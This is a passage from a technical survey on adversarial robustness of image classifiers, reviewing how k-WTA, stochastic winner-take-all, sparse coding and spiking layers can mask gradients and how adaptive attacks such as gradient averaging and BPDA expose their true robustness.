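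They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction, changing the image by at most 0.1%. Even over this tiny range, the margin jumped abruptly between roughly constant plateaus. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau, which is far narrower than the perturbation budget of about 3%.

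Their final attack estimated an average gradient over the surrounding region. At each of 100 steps, it drew 20,000 random perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, arranged in opposite pairs. This required two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training, and from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

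A k-WTA network is deterministic, so the attacker has to supply the randomness by adding noise to the image. Averaging over noisy copies works because the loss can have a clear trend over a distance of 8/255 even if its local slope doesn't reflect it. For example, the loss could repeatedly fall by 0.001 over a distance of 0.001 and then jump up by 0.002. Its local slope would be −1 almost everywhere, but its overall slope would be +1. Comparing the loss 0.03 ahead with the loss 0.03 behind would reveal the upward trend.

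In many dimensions, the same comparison gives the gradient of the smoothed loss, which is the average of $L(x + \delta)$ over normally distributed noise δ with standard deviation σ:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\delta\,\big(L(x+\delta) - L(x-\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The formula weights each random direction by how much higher the loss is on one side of the image than on the other. It uses only loss values, so it includes the jumps. It needs many samples because each pair measures the trend in only one direction, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 perturbations, or 10,000 pairs. The attack uses the smoothed loss only to guide the search, and it succeeds only if the original network misclassifies the final image.

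Averaging the gradients at the noisy points is a different calculation. Every local gradient on the staircase is −1, so their average is also −1 and leaves out the risers. It is unclear which calculation Tramèr and colleagues used. Their formula averages gradients, but they call the attack black-box, meaning that it uses only the network's outputs. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, identify it as NES, a method that estimates the gradient from outputs.

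Averaging gradients may still work well in practice, since real plateaus need not slope against the overall trend. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a k-WTA network using PGD on the loss averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. Differentiating that average in the usual way gives the average of the gradients. On 100 test images, the network's accuracy was 67% under the original attack and 9% under this one.

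Part of that drop came from fixing an unrelated mistake. The original PGD code returned the last image it reached, even if it had found an adversarial example earlier and then moved away from it. This happened for 23 of the 100 images, so keeping the earlier successes would by itself have lowered accuracy to 44%. Such mistakes matter more on a jagged loss surface, where one more step can undo a success. Two versions of PGD from AutoAttack, without averaging, lowered accuracy only to 35% and 28%.

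Pintor and colleagues also propose a quick check for this problem. It samples 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of an image and raises a warning if their loss differs from the image's by an average of 10% or more. The check flagged all ten images they tried on the k-WTA network but did not flag an undefended network or an ordinary adversarially trained one.

Standard attack packages can miss most of a network's weakness. Yao and colleagues built a program that searches for the combination of attacks, losses and settings that works best on a given network. With a budget of 4/255, AutoAttack left an adversarially trained k-WTA network with 64.91% accuracy, and the first attack the program found left 63.56%. When they allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, accuracy fell to 17.70%. In a separate test at 8/255, AutoAttack left only 5.40% and the program left 2.31%, although Yao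 and colleagues had deliberately removed NES from its options.

### Why adversarial training got worse

The adversarially trained k-WTA network kept 0.16% accuracy. A ReLU network with the same training had kept 43.6% in Xiao and colleagues' tests. A stronger attack might lower the ReLU figure somewhat, but adversarially trained ReLU networks have generally remained robust under adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that k-WTA makes adversarial training worse.

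Adversarial training tries to find weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y; w)\Big].$$

In practice, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with an attack that searches for a high-loss perturbation of each training image. The weight update then lowers the loss at that point. Xiao and colleagues used PGD with eight steps. If jumps in the loss keep PGD from finding the worst perturbations, training lowers the loss at the points PGD does reach without targeting the others, and the network learns to resist something close to random noise.

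The training loss also falls if the weights change so that PGD fails more often, and the objective does not favour moving the decision boundary instead. This probably happened to the network in Gomes's experiments that was trained against FGSM and lost all its accuracy under PGD. When a network has been trained against PGD, testing it with PGD does not reveal the problem, because the attack misses the same perturbations that it missed during training. This explains how the k-WTA network could score seven points above the ReLU network and still have almost no robustness.

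Tramèr and colleagues recommend training against a strong adaptive attack. For k-WTA, with 20,000 evaluations for each of the eight steps, this would take 160,000 evaluations per training image in every pass through the data, compared with eight for ordinary PGD. An estimate that uses fewer evaluations might be good enough for training, but the defence would lose one of its main attractions, which was that it needed almost no extra computation.

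### Choosing the winner at random

Xiao and colleagues also tested LWTA networks with a fixed rule for choosing the winner. With ordinary training and γ = 0.1, these networks had 3.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 13.1% for k-WTA. The researchers took this as a reason to prefer k-WTA, but since their attacks led them to overestimate its robustness, the comparison may only show which layer interferes more with PGD.

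In *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021) made the choice of winner random. Each block contains two or four units, and a softmax converts their activities into probabilities of winning. With activities of 2 and 1, for example, the first unit wins about 73% of the time. The winner passes on its value and the others output zero. The network also drops connections at random, with probabilities learned during training, and averages its logits over five runs to make a prediction.

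To separate the effects of these components, they attacked five MNIST networks using PGD with a budget of 0.3. None of the networks had adversarial training, and all five classified more than 99% of clean digits correctly.

| Network | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 8.2 |
| LWTA, strongest unit wins | 30.2 |
| LWTA, strongest unit wins, random connections | 89.0 |
| LWTA, random winner | 90.0 |
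| LWTA, random winner and random connections | 93.5 |

Either source of randomness alone raises accuracy to about 90%. Panousis and colleagues conclude that randomness makes the network robust, but the same pattern would appear if randomness only made the gradient that PGD follows unreliable. On CIFAR-10, their full method raised accuracy under PGD from 7.0% to 81.4%, again without adversarial training. That is suspiciously close to the method's clean accuracy, which is only 5.5 points higher.

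Other evidence in the paper also points to masking. The logits barely changed while PGD ran, and Panousis and colleagues write that the attacker is "completely obstructed" from using gradient information. They also report larger distances to the decision boundary, but they measured these with a version of DeepFool, which also follows the gradient. They took their attack settings from an earlier defence based on error-correcting codes, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. Panousis and colleagues report no attack that averages over the network's randomness.

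*Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021), a follow-up paper, filled part of this gap. It combined random winners with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Its largest network had 92.26% accuracy on clean images and 84.3% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 85.41% and 55.78% for the same architecture with ReLU. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 82.60% with random winners, about 17 points higher than the best earlier defence in the paper's comparison.

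They then averaged 20 gradients at each step to reduce the effect of the random choices. With averaging, one of AutoAttack's PGD variants, the one with the normalized logit loss, lowered accuracy to 79.00%. They call the decrease negligible, but this single attack lowered accuracy further than all four AutoAttack attacks had without averaging, so those attacks had evidently been weaker than they could have been. Twenty samples is also few compared with the thousands that k-WTA required.

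More samples might not be enough, because the input changes both the winner's value and each unit's chance of winning. When the choice of winner is hard, each run's gradient includes only the first effect, so averaging the gradients still leaves out the second. Panousis and colleagues already use a smooth version of the random choice in training, and an attacker could use it in the backward pass. They report no attack that does this, and none that averages over noise in the image. Adversarial training may give these networks some real robustness, but 79.00% is probably a considerable overestimate.

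### Recent work on lateral inhibition

Inhibition can weaken the smaller responses without setting them to zero. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, each hidden neuron receives inhibition in proportion to the mean activity of all the others. This inhibition changes gradually with the input, so it does not cause the jumps that k-WTA does. The paper uses the layer to speed up grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data, and does not test it as a defence.

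Cohen and Gilmore use a form of lateral inhibition that depends on each unit's surroundings. Their Game of Life rule averages the activity of a unit's eight neighbours in the layer's input, on a scale from 0 to 1, and passes the average through two smooth gates. One gate opens when the average is near 5/8 and sets the output of units that are off. The other opens when it is near 3/8 and sets the output of units that are on. Units between off and on get a mixture of the two gates' outputs.

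They used three kinds of pixel noise at nine levels of severity and report substantial gains in accuracy, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. These gains do not show how well the network would withstand a perturbation chosen by an attacker, and the layer could weaken a gradient attack. The layer multiplies the gradient that passes through each unit's own activity by roughly the difference between the two gates, so little of that gradient gets through where the gates are about equally open. The gradient also passes through the gates themselves, and an attack would need to follow both paths.

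## Sparse coding layers: where part of the robustness can be proved

A k-WTA layer ranks its units and keeps a fixed number of them. In sparse coding the number varies, because a unit stays active only if it helps reconstruct the input. Sparse coding takes more computation, but it allows a proof, for some inputs, that no small perturbation changes the prediction.

### How units compete to explain an image

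Sparse coding represents an image $x$ as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. The patterns, called atoms, are the columns $d_i$ of a matrix $D$, and each has length 1. The code $a$ contains the weights and minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a less accurate reconstruction.

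The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) solves this problem with a network of simulated neurons. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, use a version with non-negative outputs:

$$\tau\,\frac{du_k}{dt} = d_k^\top x - u_k - \sum_{n \neq k} (d_k^\top d_n)\,a_n, \qquad a_k = \max(0,\ u_k - \lambda).$$

Each unit has an internal state $u_k$, similar to a neuron's membrane potential. The match between the image and the unit's atom raises this state. Other active units inhibit the unit in proportion to the overlap between their atoms and its own. The unit produces an output only if its state exceeds the threshold λ.

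Suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.8, the image is identical to the first atom, and λ is 0.1. The inputs to the two units are 1 and 0.8. A ReLU layer with the same threshold would output 0.9 and 0.7. In the LCA, the first unit's output also settles at 0.9, but it inhibits the second unit by 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The second unit's state falls to 0.08, below the threshold, so its output is zero and the first atom alone represents the image.

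The ReLU layer in effect does only the first step of this computation. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) turns ordinary networks into sparse coding networks by adding more steps.

### Why small perturbations may have little effect

The threshold discards some perturbations completely. In the example, the second unit is 0.02 below its threshold, and no perturbation with an L2 norm below about 0.033 can switch it on. In the ReLU layer, the second unit is already active, so it passes on even the smallest change along its atom.

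Competition removes other perturbations. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, give the derivative of the active part of the code as

$$J_+ = (D_+^\top D_+)^{-1} D_+^\top,$$

where $D_+$ contains only the active atoms. Multiplying a perturbation by this matrix removes any part of it that the active atoms cannot reproduce. One of their 784-pixel digits had 122 active atoms, so on average the code would ignore about 84% of the energy of random noise.

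Paiton and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. The images that produce a given response in a ReLU unit form a flat surface perpendicular to its weights, so an image can change a lot along that surface without changing the response. In a sparse coding layer, the surface bends away from the origin, and the response drops as the image becomes less like the unit's preferred pattern. They measured the curvature for 100 units in 600 planes each, and found the expected curvature in nearly all the planes relevant to natural images. It was stronger in larger dictionaries.

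An efficient attack moves at right angles to such a surface. Paiton and colleagues argue that the curvature turns this direction towards the patterns the units respond to, so the attacker has to make a change that is meaningful to a viewer. They measured the curvature from responses to a grid of images, without using gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain the result. But the curvature is a property of single units, and a classifier that combines many units can still have a nearby decision boundary.

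### How the layer can mask gradients

An inactive unit has a derivative of zero, so the gradient does not show that the second unit in the example is close to its threshold. This matters little with the soft threshold above, because the output rises gradually from zero and an attack that recomputes the gradient soon detects the change. With a hard threshold, a unit outputs its whole state as soon as that state exceeds λ, so its output jumps from 0 to λ. As in a k-WTA layer, the gradient does not reflect this jump.

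The iterations are another obstacle. Backpropagating through an LCA means unrolling it into one layer per step, as with PixelDefend, and an attacker may unroll only a few steps to save time. How much this matters depends on the direction of the perturbation. Some combinations of active atoms nearly cancel, and the code is very sensitive to image changes in those directions. If σ is the singular value of $D_+$ for a direction, the code's true sensitivity is 1/σ. Once the active set has settled, backpropagating through $T$ steps of size $h$ recovers only the fraction

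$$1 - (1 - h\sigma^2)^T$$

of that sensitivity. With 25 steps of size 0.1, this is 93% for σ = 1 but only 6% for σ = 0.158, the smallest value that Luther and Seung measured for one digit. The attack therefore underestimates the directions that would help it most. If the deployed network also stops after 25 steps, however, the shorter calculation is correct, and the network really is less sensitive in those directions. For a fully converged code, the attacker can avoid unrolling by using the formula for $J_+$.

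### A guarantee based on the gap below the threshold

In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) proved a robustness guarantee that does not depend on which attack is used. It applies to a linear classifier on top of an exactly solved sparse code, with perturbations measured in L2.

The proof starts from the residual $r = x - Da$, the part of the image that the code does not reconstruct. At the exact solution, the absolute overlap $|d_i^\top r|$ equals λ for every active atom and is at most λ for every inactive one. The difference $\lambda - |d_i^\top r|$ is therefore how much an atom's overlap can increase before the atom can become active. If the $p$ atoms are sorted from the smallest difference to the largest, the encoder gap $g_s$ is the difference for atom $s+1$, so at least $p - s$ atoms have a difference of at least $g_s$.

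If an attacker changes the image by at most ε, each atom's overlap with the image also changes by at most ε. Sulam and colleagues show that the reconstruction $Da$ moves by at most ε too, even if some atoms switch on or off. Each atom's overlap with the residual therefore changes by at most 2ε. If $g_s$ is larger than 2ε, the $p - s$ atoms with the most room all stay inactive, but the other $s$ atoms may still switch on or off.

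The old and new codes therefore use only the same $s$ atoms. If those atoms are close to perpendicular, a small change in the reconstruction means a small change in the code, and so a small change in the margin $m$. The resulting certified radius is

$$\varepsilon(x) = \max_s\ \min\left\{\frac{g_s}{2},\ \frac{m\sqrt{1 - \mu_{s-1}}}{c}\right\}.$$

Here $\mu_{s-1}$ is the largest total overlap between one atom and any $s-1$ others, and $c$ is the largest L2 distance between the classifier's weights for two classes. The formula applies only if the prediction is correct and $\mu_{s-1}$ is below 1. A larger $s$ widens the gap but also increases the total overlap, so the formula uses the best $s$ for each image.

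For invented values of $g_s$ = 0.12, $m$ = 0.3, $\mu_{s-1}$ = 0.36 and $c$ = 2, the two limits are 0.06 and 0.12. The certified radius is the smaller limit, 0.06, which comes from the gap.

The bound is conservative. In the two-atom example, the gap is 0.02, so the theorem guarantees that the second unit stays off for perturbations up to 0.01, while the true limit is about 0.033. Some of this slack is easy to remove. The residual is the projection of the image onto a convex set, so perturbing the image by ε moves the residual by at most ε. A gap larger than ε, rather than 2ε, is therefore enough.

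Sulam and colleagues first tested the guarantee on artificial data, with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions. PGD attacks changed no labels within the certified radius. They then trained a classifier with 256 atoms on MNIST and used 200 test digits to plot its certified accuracy, the share of digits it labels correctly and can certify at a given radius. The curves were comparable to those from randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by adding random noise to its input many times. Randomized smoothing changes the classifier and its guarantee holds with high probability, whereas the sparse coding certificate is deterministic, needs no such change and takes little computation.

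No atom can have more room than λ, so the certified radius cannot exceed λ/2, which is 0.1 for the MNIST model with λ = 0.2 and 0.15 for the one with λ = 0.3. The theory assumes images with an L2 length of at most 1. Raising λ allows larger radii but also makes the code cruder and can lower accuracy.

They also bound how much worse the robust loss can be on new data than on the training data. The bound is too loose to be useful for their MNIST model. With 784 pixels, 256 atoms and 60,000 training images, the bound's main term is more than six times the largest possible loss. The certificates for individual images do not depend on this bound.

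### Front ends that discard small coefficients

Other defences put a simpler sparse layer in front of an ordinary network. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) transforms each image into wavelets (small, localized wave patterns), keeps the $K$ largest coefficients and converts these back into an image. The wavelets are perpendicular to each other, so no competition between them is needed.

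Their analysis has a condition similar to the encoder gap. If the smallest coefficient kept is more than $2\varepsilon$ times the largest L1 norm of any wavelet, an L∞ perturbation of size ε cannot change which coefficients the layer keeps. Only the part of the perturbation that lies along the $K$ wavelets with kept coefficients then reaches the classifier. For a linear classifier with random weights and $N$ inputs, this reduces the perturbation's effect by a factor of roughly $K/N$ if the attacker ignores the front end. If the attacker accounts for it, the reduction is smaller by a factor that grows with a power of log $N$, provided that the wavelets are localized. These reductions hold for typical random classifiers, so they don't certify any particular network.

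The first test used a linear classifier on 3s and 7s with an attack budget of 0.1. The attack lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.64% to 0.25%. With a front end that kept 2% of the coefficients, accuracy was 98.37% under an attack that ignored the front end and 95.37% under one designed for it.

For a small convolutional network on all ten digits, the budget was 0.2 and the front end kept 3.5% of the coefficients. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues adapted their attacks in three ways. Under PGD with 100 random restarts, accuracy was 64.62% when the backward pass treated the front end as if it did nothing, 65.48% when the attack projected the gradient onto the wavelets that the front end keeps, and 61.04% when it repeatedly updated that projection as the image changed, compared with 5.12% for the undefended network.

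Because the attacks were adapted to the defense, this is fairly good evidence of some real robustness on MNIST. However, the best attack without random restarts left accuracy above 73%, so the result depends heavily on how thoroughly the attack searches. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report no query attack.

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues built a more drastic version for CIFAR-10 in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Their front end divides the image into overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels and compares each patch with 500 learned atoms. It keeps the $T$ = 15 strongest matches and drops any below a threshold. It then reduces each remaining match to its sign, +1 or −1, multiplied by a fixed number for each atom. A small decoder network converts the result back to the original image size for a standard classifier.

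The threshold is three times the largest change that an L∞ perturbation within the design budget can make to a match. An attacker can therefore switch a value from +1 to 0 or from 0 to +1, but not from +1 to −1. The attacker also cannot slightly adjust a value that stays on.

The quantization also makes the derivative zero almost everywhere, so an unmodified gradient attack would fail. Bakiskan and colleagues replaced it in the backward pass with a smooth curve and let the gradient pass through the 30 strongest matches instead of 15. They ran 40 steps of PGD with 100 restarts:

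| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.6 | L1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.41 | 43.27 | 52.09 | 19.98 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 75.17 | 45.79 | 51.35 | 21.15 |
| Sparse front end, clean training only | 85.45 | 37.33 | 60.47 | 47.13 |

The front end does worse than adversarial training against L∞ attacks but better against L2 and L1 attacks. The adversarially trained networks were trained only on L∞ attacks, so they were at a disadvantage in the other two norms.

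The accuracies for the front end are probably too high. Increasing the number of restarts from 10 to 100 lowered its L∞ accuracy from 46.89% to 38.43%, even without the change to 30 matches, and more restarts might lower it further. Averaging gradients over nearby images changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but Bakiskan and colleagues used only 40 images, all within one attack step of the current one. The successful attack on k-WTA used far more images, spread much farther apart.

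The query attacks give only weak evidence that the front end is robust. One that uses only predicted labels needed an average L2 perturbation of 3.04 to fool the front end, compared with 0.88 for adversarial training. Yet among images that each network had classified correctly, PGD with an L2 budget of 0.6 fooled the front end on 29% and adversarial training on 34%. Either the remaining images are exceptionally far from the front end's decision boundary, or the query attack did a poor job of finding that boundary. Another query attack, ZOO, succeeded on only 7% of images. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that ZOO changes one pixel at a time, which hardly affects the front end, and they rightly do not count this result as evidence of security.

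### LCANets and their audio successor

*LCANets* (Teti, Kenyon and colleagues, 2022) used a full LCA as the first layer of a convolutional network. The resulting networks were much more accurate than standard ones on corrupted images. The researchers also made what they describe as the first attacks with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network, and found such layers "not very robust to white-box attacks". Earlier work, including that of Paiton and colleagues, had reported better resistance to attacks. An LCA layer did make adversarially trained networks more robust, so it may still be useful alongside other defences.

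In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) applied the design to audio and used LCA in several layers. They trained small networks to recognize the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop". Their attacks changed a numerical summary of each recording's frequencies, not the sound itself.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.016 | Budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, FGSM | 86.6 | 43.9 | 19.6 | 1.7 |
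| Standard network, PGD | 86.6 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| One LCA layer, FGSM | 93.9 | 26.1 | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| One LCA layer, PGD | 93.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two LCA layers, FGSM | 95.0 | 67.9 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Two LCA layers, PGD | 95.0 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 56.7 |

With one LCA layer, PGD reduces the network's accuracy to nearly zero, which agrees with the finding of Teti and colleagues. With two layers, the network seems far more robust, but the results suggest gradient masking. PGD does less damage than FGSM at the two larger budgets, when it should do at least as much, and tripling the budget lowers accuracy under PGD by only about two points. Dibbo and colleagues do not describe any attack adapted to the LCA layers.

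Adversarial examples made on a substitute network, at a budget of 0.05, left the standard network with 86.0% accuracy and the two-layer LCA network with 90.5%. Random noise of the same nominal size left them with 85.6% and 90.0%. This attack was therefore no more effective than noise, and its results cannot show whether PGD failed because of masking.

Cazenavette and colleagues reported that computing all of a network's layers together as one sparse coding problem improved robustness on CIFAR-10. Their only attack was FGSM, which they did not adapt to the repeated computation. Since one gradient step can easily fail on an unrolled network, the result is weak evidence that the decision boundary moved.

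### Why sparse codes can be sensitive to distortions

Luther and Seung reached a less favourable conclusion about the codes themselves. They learned 784 atoms from MNIST and measured how far the code moved relative to the size of a very small change in the image. The changes were random noise, elastic warping and a step towards a different image, usually of another digit. The code was least sensitive to noise and most sensitive to warping, which does not change the digit. In the hidden layer of a network trained to classify digits, a step towards another image had more effect than warping.

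The cause is overlap between atoms. If two active atoms have an overlap of $q$, the code's sensitivity to the difference between them is $1/\sqrt{1-q}$, or about 1.6 for an overlap of 0.6. Similar atoms are often slightly shifted copies of each other, so their difference resembles a small movement of a pen stroke. Combinations of many atoms can cancel even more completely. For the digit with 122 active atoms, the highest sensitivity was 6.33, which a single pair could reach only with an overlap of 0.975.

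These results are compatible with those of Paiton and colleagues. Luther and Seung point out that adversarial perturbations for ordinary networks resemble noise, which has little effect on sparse codes, and that Paiton and colleagues claimed robustness for a classifier's output, not for the code. With enough labelled examples, a classifier can learn to ignore changes in the code that do not affect the class. In Luther and Seung's tests, a linear classifier did better on sparse codes than on pixels when it had many labels, but worse when it had few. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which cannot learn to ignore such changes, always did worse on the codes.

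An attacker who knows the dictionary can exploit the high sensitivity by putting the whole perturbation into the most sensitive direction, which for that digit looked like fine-grained noise. Random noise spreads its energy over all 784 directions. This may be why LCANets withstood random corruptions but not attacks with full knowledge of the layer.

Overlap also determines whether the certificate of Sulam and colleagues is useful. For the same digit, the code's nonzero sensitivities differ by a factor of about 20, which implies a total overlap $\mu_{s-1}$ of at least 9. The certificate requires a value below 1, so it would guarantee nothing. Sulam and colleagues added a penalty on overlap during training, and their MNIST model had only 256 atoms for 784 pixels, few enough to be nearly perpendicular. Luther and Seung suggest the same penalty as a possible remedy for the sensitivity, but expect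 it to work less well in large dictionaries. Atoms cannot all be perpendicular once they outnumber the pixels.

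## Replacing the backward pass of a layer

Bakiskan and colleagues could attack their own quantized front end only after replacing its zero derivative with the derivative of a smooth curve. This is an instance of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues developed for layers whose gradients are missing or useless.

### The procedure

Suppose that a layer $f$ has no useful derivative. The attacker chooses a differentiable function $g$ that behaves similarly, and then repeats three steps:

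1. Run the image through the real network, including $f$, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels, using the derivative of $g$ in place of the derivative of $f$.
3. Take an ordinary PGD step in the resulting direction.

The attack succeeds only if the real network misclassifies the final image. If $z = f(x)$ is the layer's output, the approximate gradient is

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L\,\big|_{z = f(x)},$$

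where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the substitute. The other factor, the gradient in the layers after $f$, is exact because it comes from the layer's true output.

Using $g$ in the forward pass as well would make that factor wrong. The later layers would receive activations that the real network never produces, and the attack would optimize against a different classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that using $g$ in both passes did not work at all on PixelDefend and was many times less effective than BPDA on thermometer encoding. Even with an exact forward pass, each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

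BPDA can also help with a layer that is already differentiable. Suppose a layer changes each pixel value $x$ to $x - 0.002\sin(1000x)$. The output never differs from the input by more than 0.002, but the derivative, $1 - 2\cos(1000x)$, oscillates between −1 and 3 about five times within a budget of 8/255. It has the wrong sign for about a third of pixel values. Treating the layer as the identity in the backward pass gives a derivative of 1 everywhere, which is less accurate at any single point but a much better guide over the whole budget.

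### Choosing a substitute

A good substitute follows the layer's behaviour over distances similar to the perturbation budget. These are reasonable choices for the layers discussed so far:

| Layer | Forward pass | Substitute in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | 1 if $u \ge \theta$, otherwise 0 | The sigmoid $\sigma((u-\theta)/s)$ |
| Top-k | Keeps the $k$ largest activities | $y_j\,\sigma((y_j - t)/s)$, with $t$ fixed halfway between the last winner and the first loser |
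| Quantizer | Rounds to the nearest level | The identity, within the quantizer's range |
| Divisive normalizer | $x_i / n_i(x)$ | $x_i / n_i$, with $n_i$ held constant |

The width $s$ determines how close to the threshold a unit must be to pass back a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 in thermometer encoding with a ramp that starts at the jump. They used the identity for JPEG compression and for reducing the number of colour levels, since the output of each operation looks much like its input.

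The top-k substitute can reveal a swap that the ordinary gradient misses. In the earlier k-WTA example, the activities were 3, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.5, the two largest survived, and the margin's gradient was (0.5, 1, 0, 0). With $t$ = 2.005 and $s$ = 0.1, the substitute changes the gradient to about (0.5, 5.5, −5.5, 0). An attack that descends this gradient lowers the second unit and raises the third, which is the change that flips the prediction.

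Holding the divisor constant in the backward pass works well when all of a normalizer's units share it. If the units have different divisors, the substitute gradient discards information about the classifier, so the attacker should also try the exact gradient.

### What the comparison measures

BPDA changes only the attack, so the classifier's weights and predictions stay the same. The A3 ablation also kept the weights, but it changed the classifier by switching off the rescaling. Suppose a network has 60% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 20% under BPDA, with the same budget, loss, and number of steps and restarts. Then at least 40 points of the apparent robustness came from masking. The true amount may be larger, because a better substitute might find more adversarial examples.

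BPDA and the ordinary attack may succeed on different images. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail on it.

### A differentiable front end that masks gradients

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe severe masking in a network with no thresholds, quantizers or other obvious obstacles to the gradient. They put a small convolutional denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. This front end has a skip connection, which adds its input to its output and usually helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the front end, for at most one epoch (one pass through the data) at a tiny learning rate, so the front end barely changed the images.

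They tested the combination on 500 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. They also built a randomized ensemble, which picks one of three models at random for each prediction and gradient.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | not run | 1 | not run |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
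| Three ResNet-18s, chosen at random | 92 | 2 | not run | 76 | not run |
| Three with front ends, chosen at random | 91 | 89 | not run separately | 74 | 3 |

The single model with the front end has essentially no robustness. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts fooled it on only about 3% of images, but BPDA with ten steps and five restarts fooled it on all of them. AutoAttack's gradient attacks include FAB, whose designers had presented it as resistant to gradient masking.

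The gradient-free Square Attack also exposed the problem in the single model. It did not expose it in the ensemble, but the front end was not responsible, because an ensemble of three plain ResNet-18s did just as well against this attack. Random switching makes the scores unreliable, which hampers a query attack, and the front end hampers a gradient attack. With both, the ensemble kept 70% accuracy under Square Attack combined with the AutoAttack variant for randomized models. PGD alone broke the plain ensemble because its three models share an architecture, so one adversarial image usually fools all of them.

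The attack that Boytsov and colleagues call BPDA is simpler than the standard procedure. They take the classifier's gradient at the raw image instead of at the front end's output, so the front end doesn't affect the search direction. This makes the attack very similar to a transfer attack from the bare classifier. It works because the front end hardly changes the image, and the result is still valid because they tested the final images on the complete model.

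Their results with adversarially trained classifiers are a better warning because the inflated score was plausible. Behind the front end, a classifier trained at a budget of 8/255 kept 82.6% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and 60.8% once Square Attack was added. Adversarial images made on the bare classifier lowered that accuracy to 43.6%. Training had given the classifier some real robustness, but the front end made it look almost twice as high.

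Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical errors and found none. They did not establish how the front end spoils the gradient, though rapid small variations like those of the sine function above may be the cause. The recipe worked every time, on three datasets and several architectures, so a designer could produce similar masking by accident.

### Spiking networks and their surrogate gradients

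Each neuron in a spiking neural network applies a hard threshold to a stored value called the membrane potential. At each time step, the neuron adds its weighted inputs to the potential. If the potential reaches the threshold, the neuron outputs a spike of 1 and resets. Otherwise it outputs 0. Researchers like these networks partly because special-purpose chips can run them with very little energy.

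The derivative of a spike with respect to the potential $v$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. To train the network at all, designers replace it in the backward pass with a surrogate gradient, such as the triangle

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\max(0,\ \gamma - |v - V_{th}|),$$

where $V_{th}$ is the threshold and γ the width. This is the same substitution as in BPDA, but designers choose the surrogate because it trains the weights well. It need not be a good guide to changing the pixels, and an attack that reuses it can miss many adversarial examples.

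*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) explains why the surrogate's width matters. If the surrogate is too narrow, most neurons fall outside it and pass back no gradient. If it is too wide, neurons far from firing contribute as much as those that a small perturbation could switch, and the gradient no longer follows the loss.

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, measured the effect with 19 different backward passes. One of their networks, an adversarially trained VGG-16 with 90% of its connections removed, had 87.4% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They attacked it using FGSM at 8/255:

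| Backward pass | Accuracy under FGSM (%) |
|---|---|
| Triangle, width 0.25 | 81.3 |
| Triangle, width 0.5 | 44.2 |
| Triangle, width 1 (used in training) | 38.8 |
| Triangle, width 2 | 54.5 |
| Triangle, width 3 | 67.6 |
| Best single surrogate, an exponential curve | 34.3 |
| Identity | 85.8 |
| All 19, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails | 27.8 |

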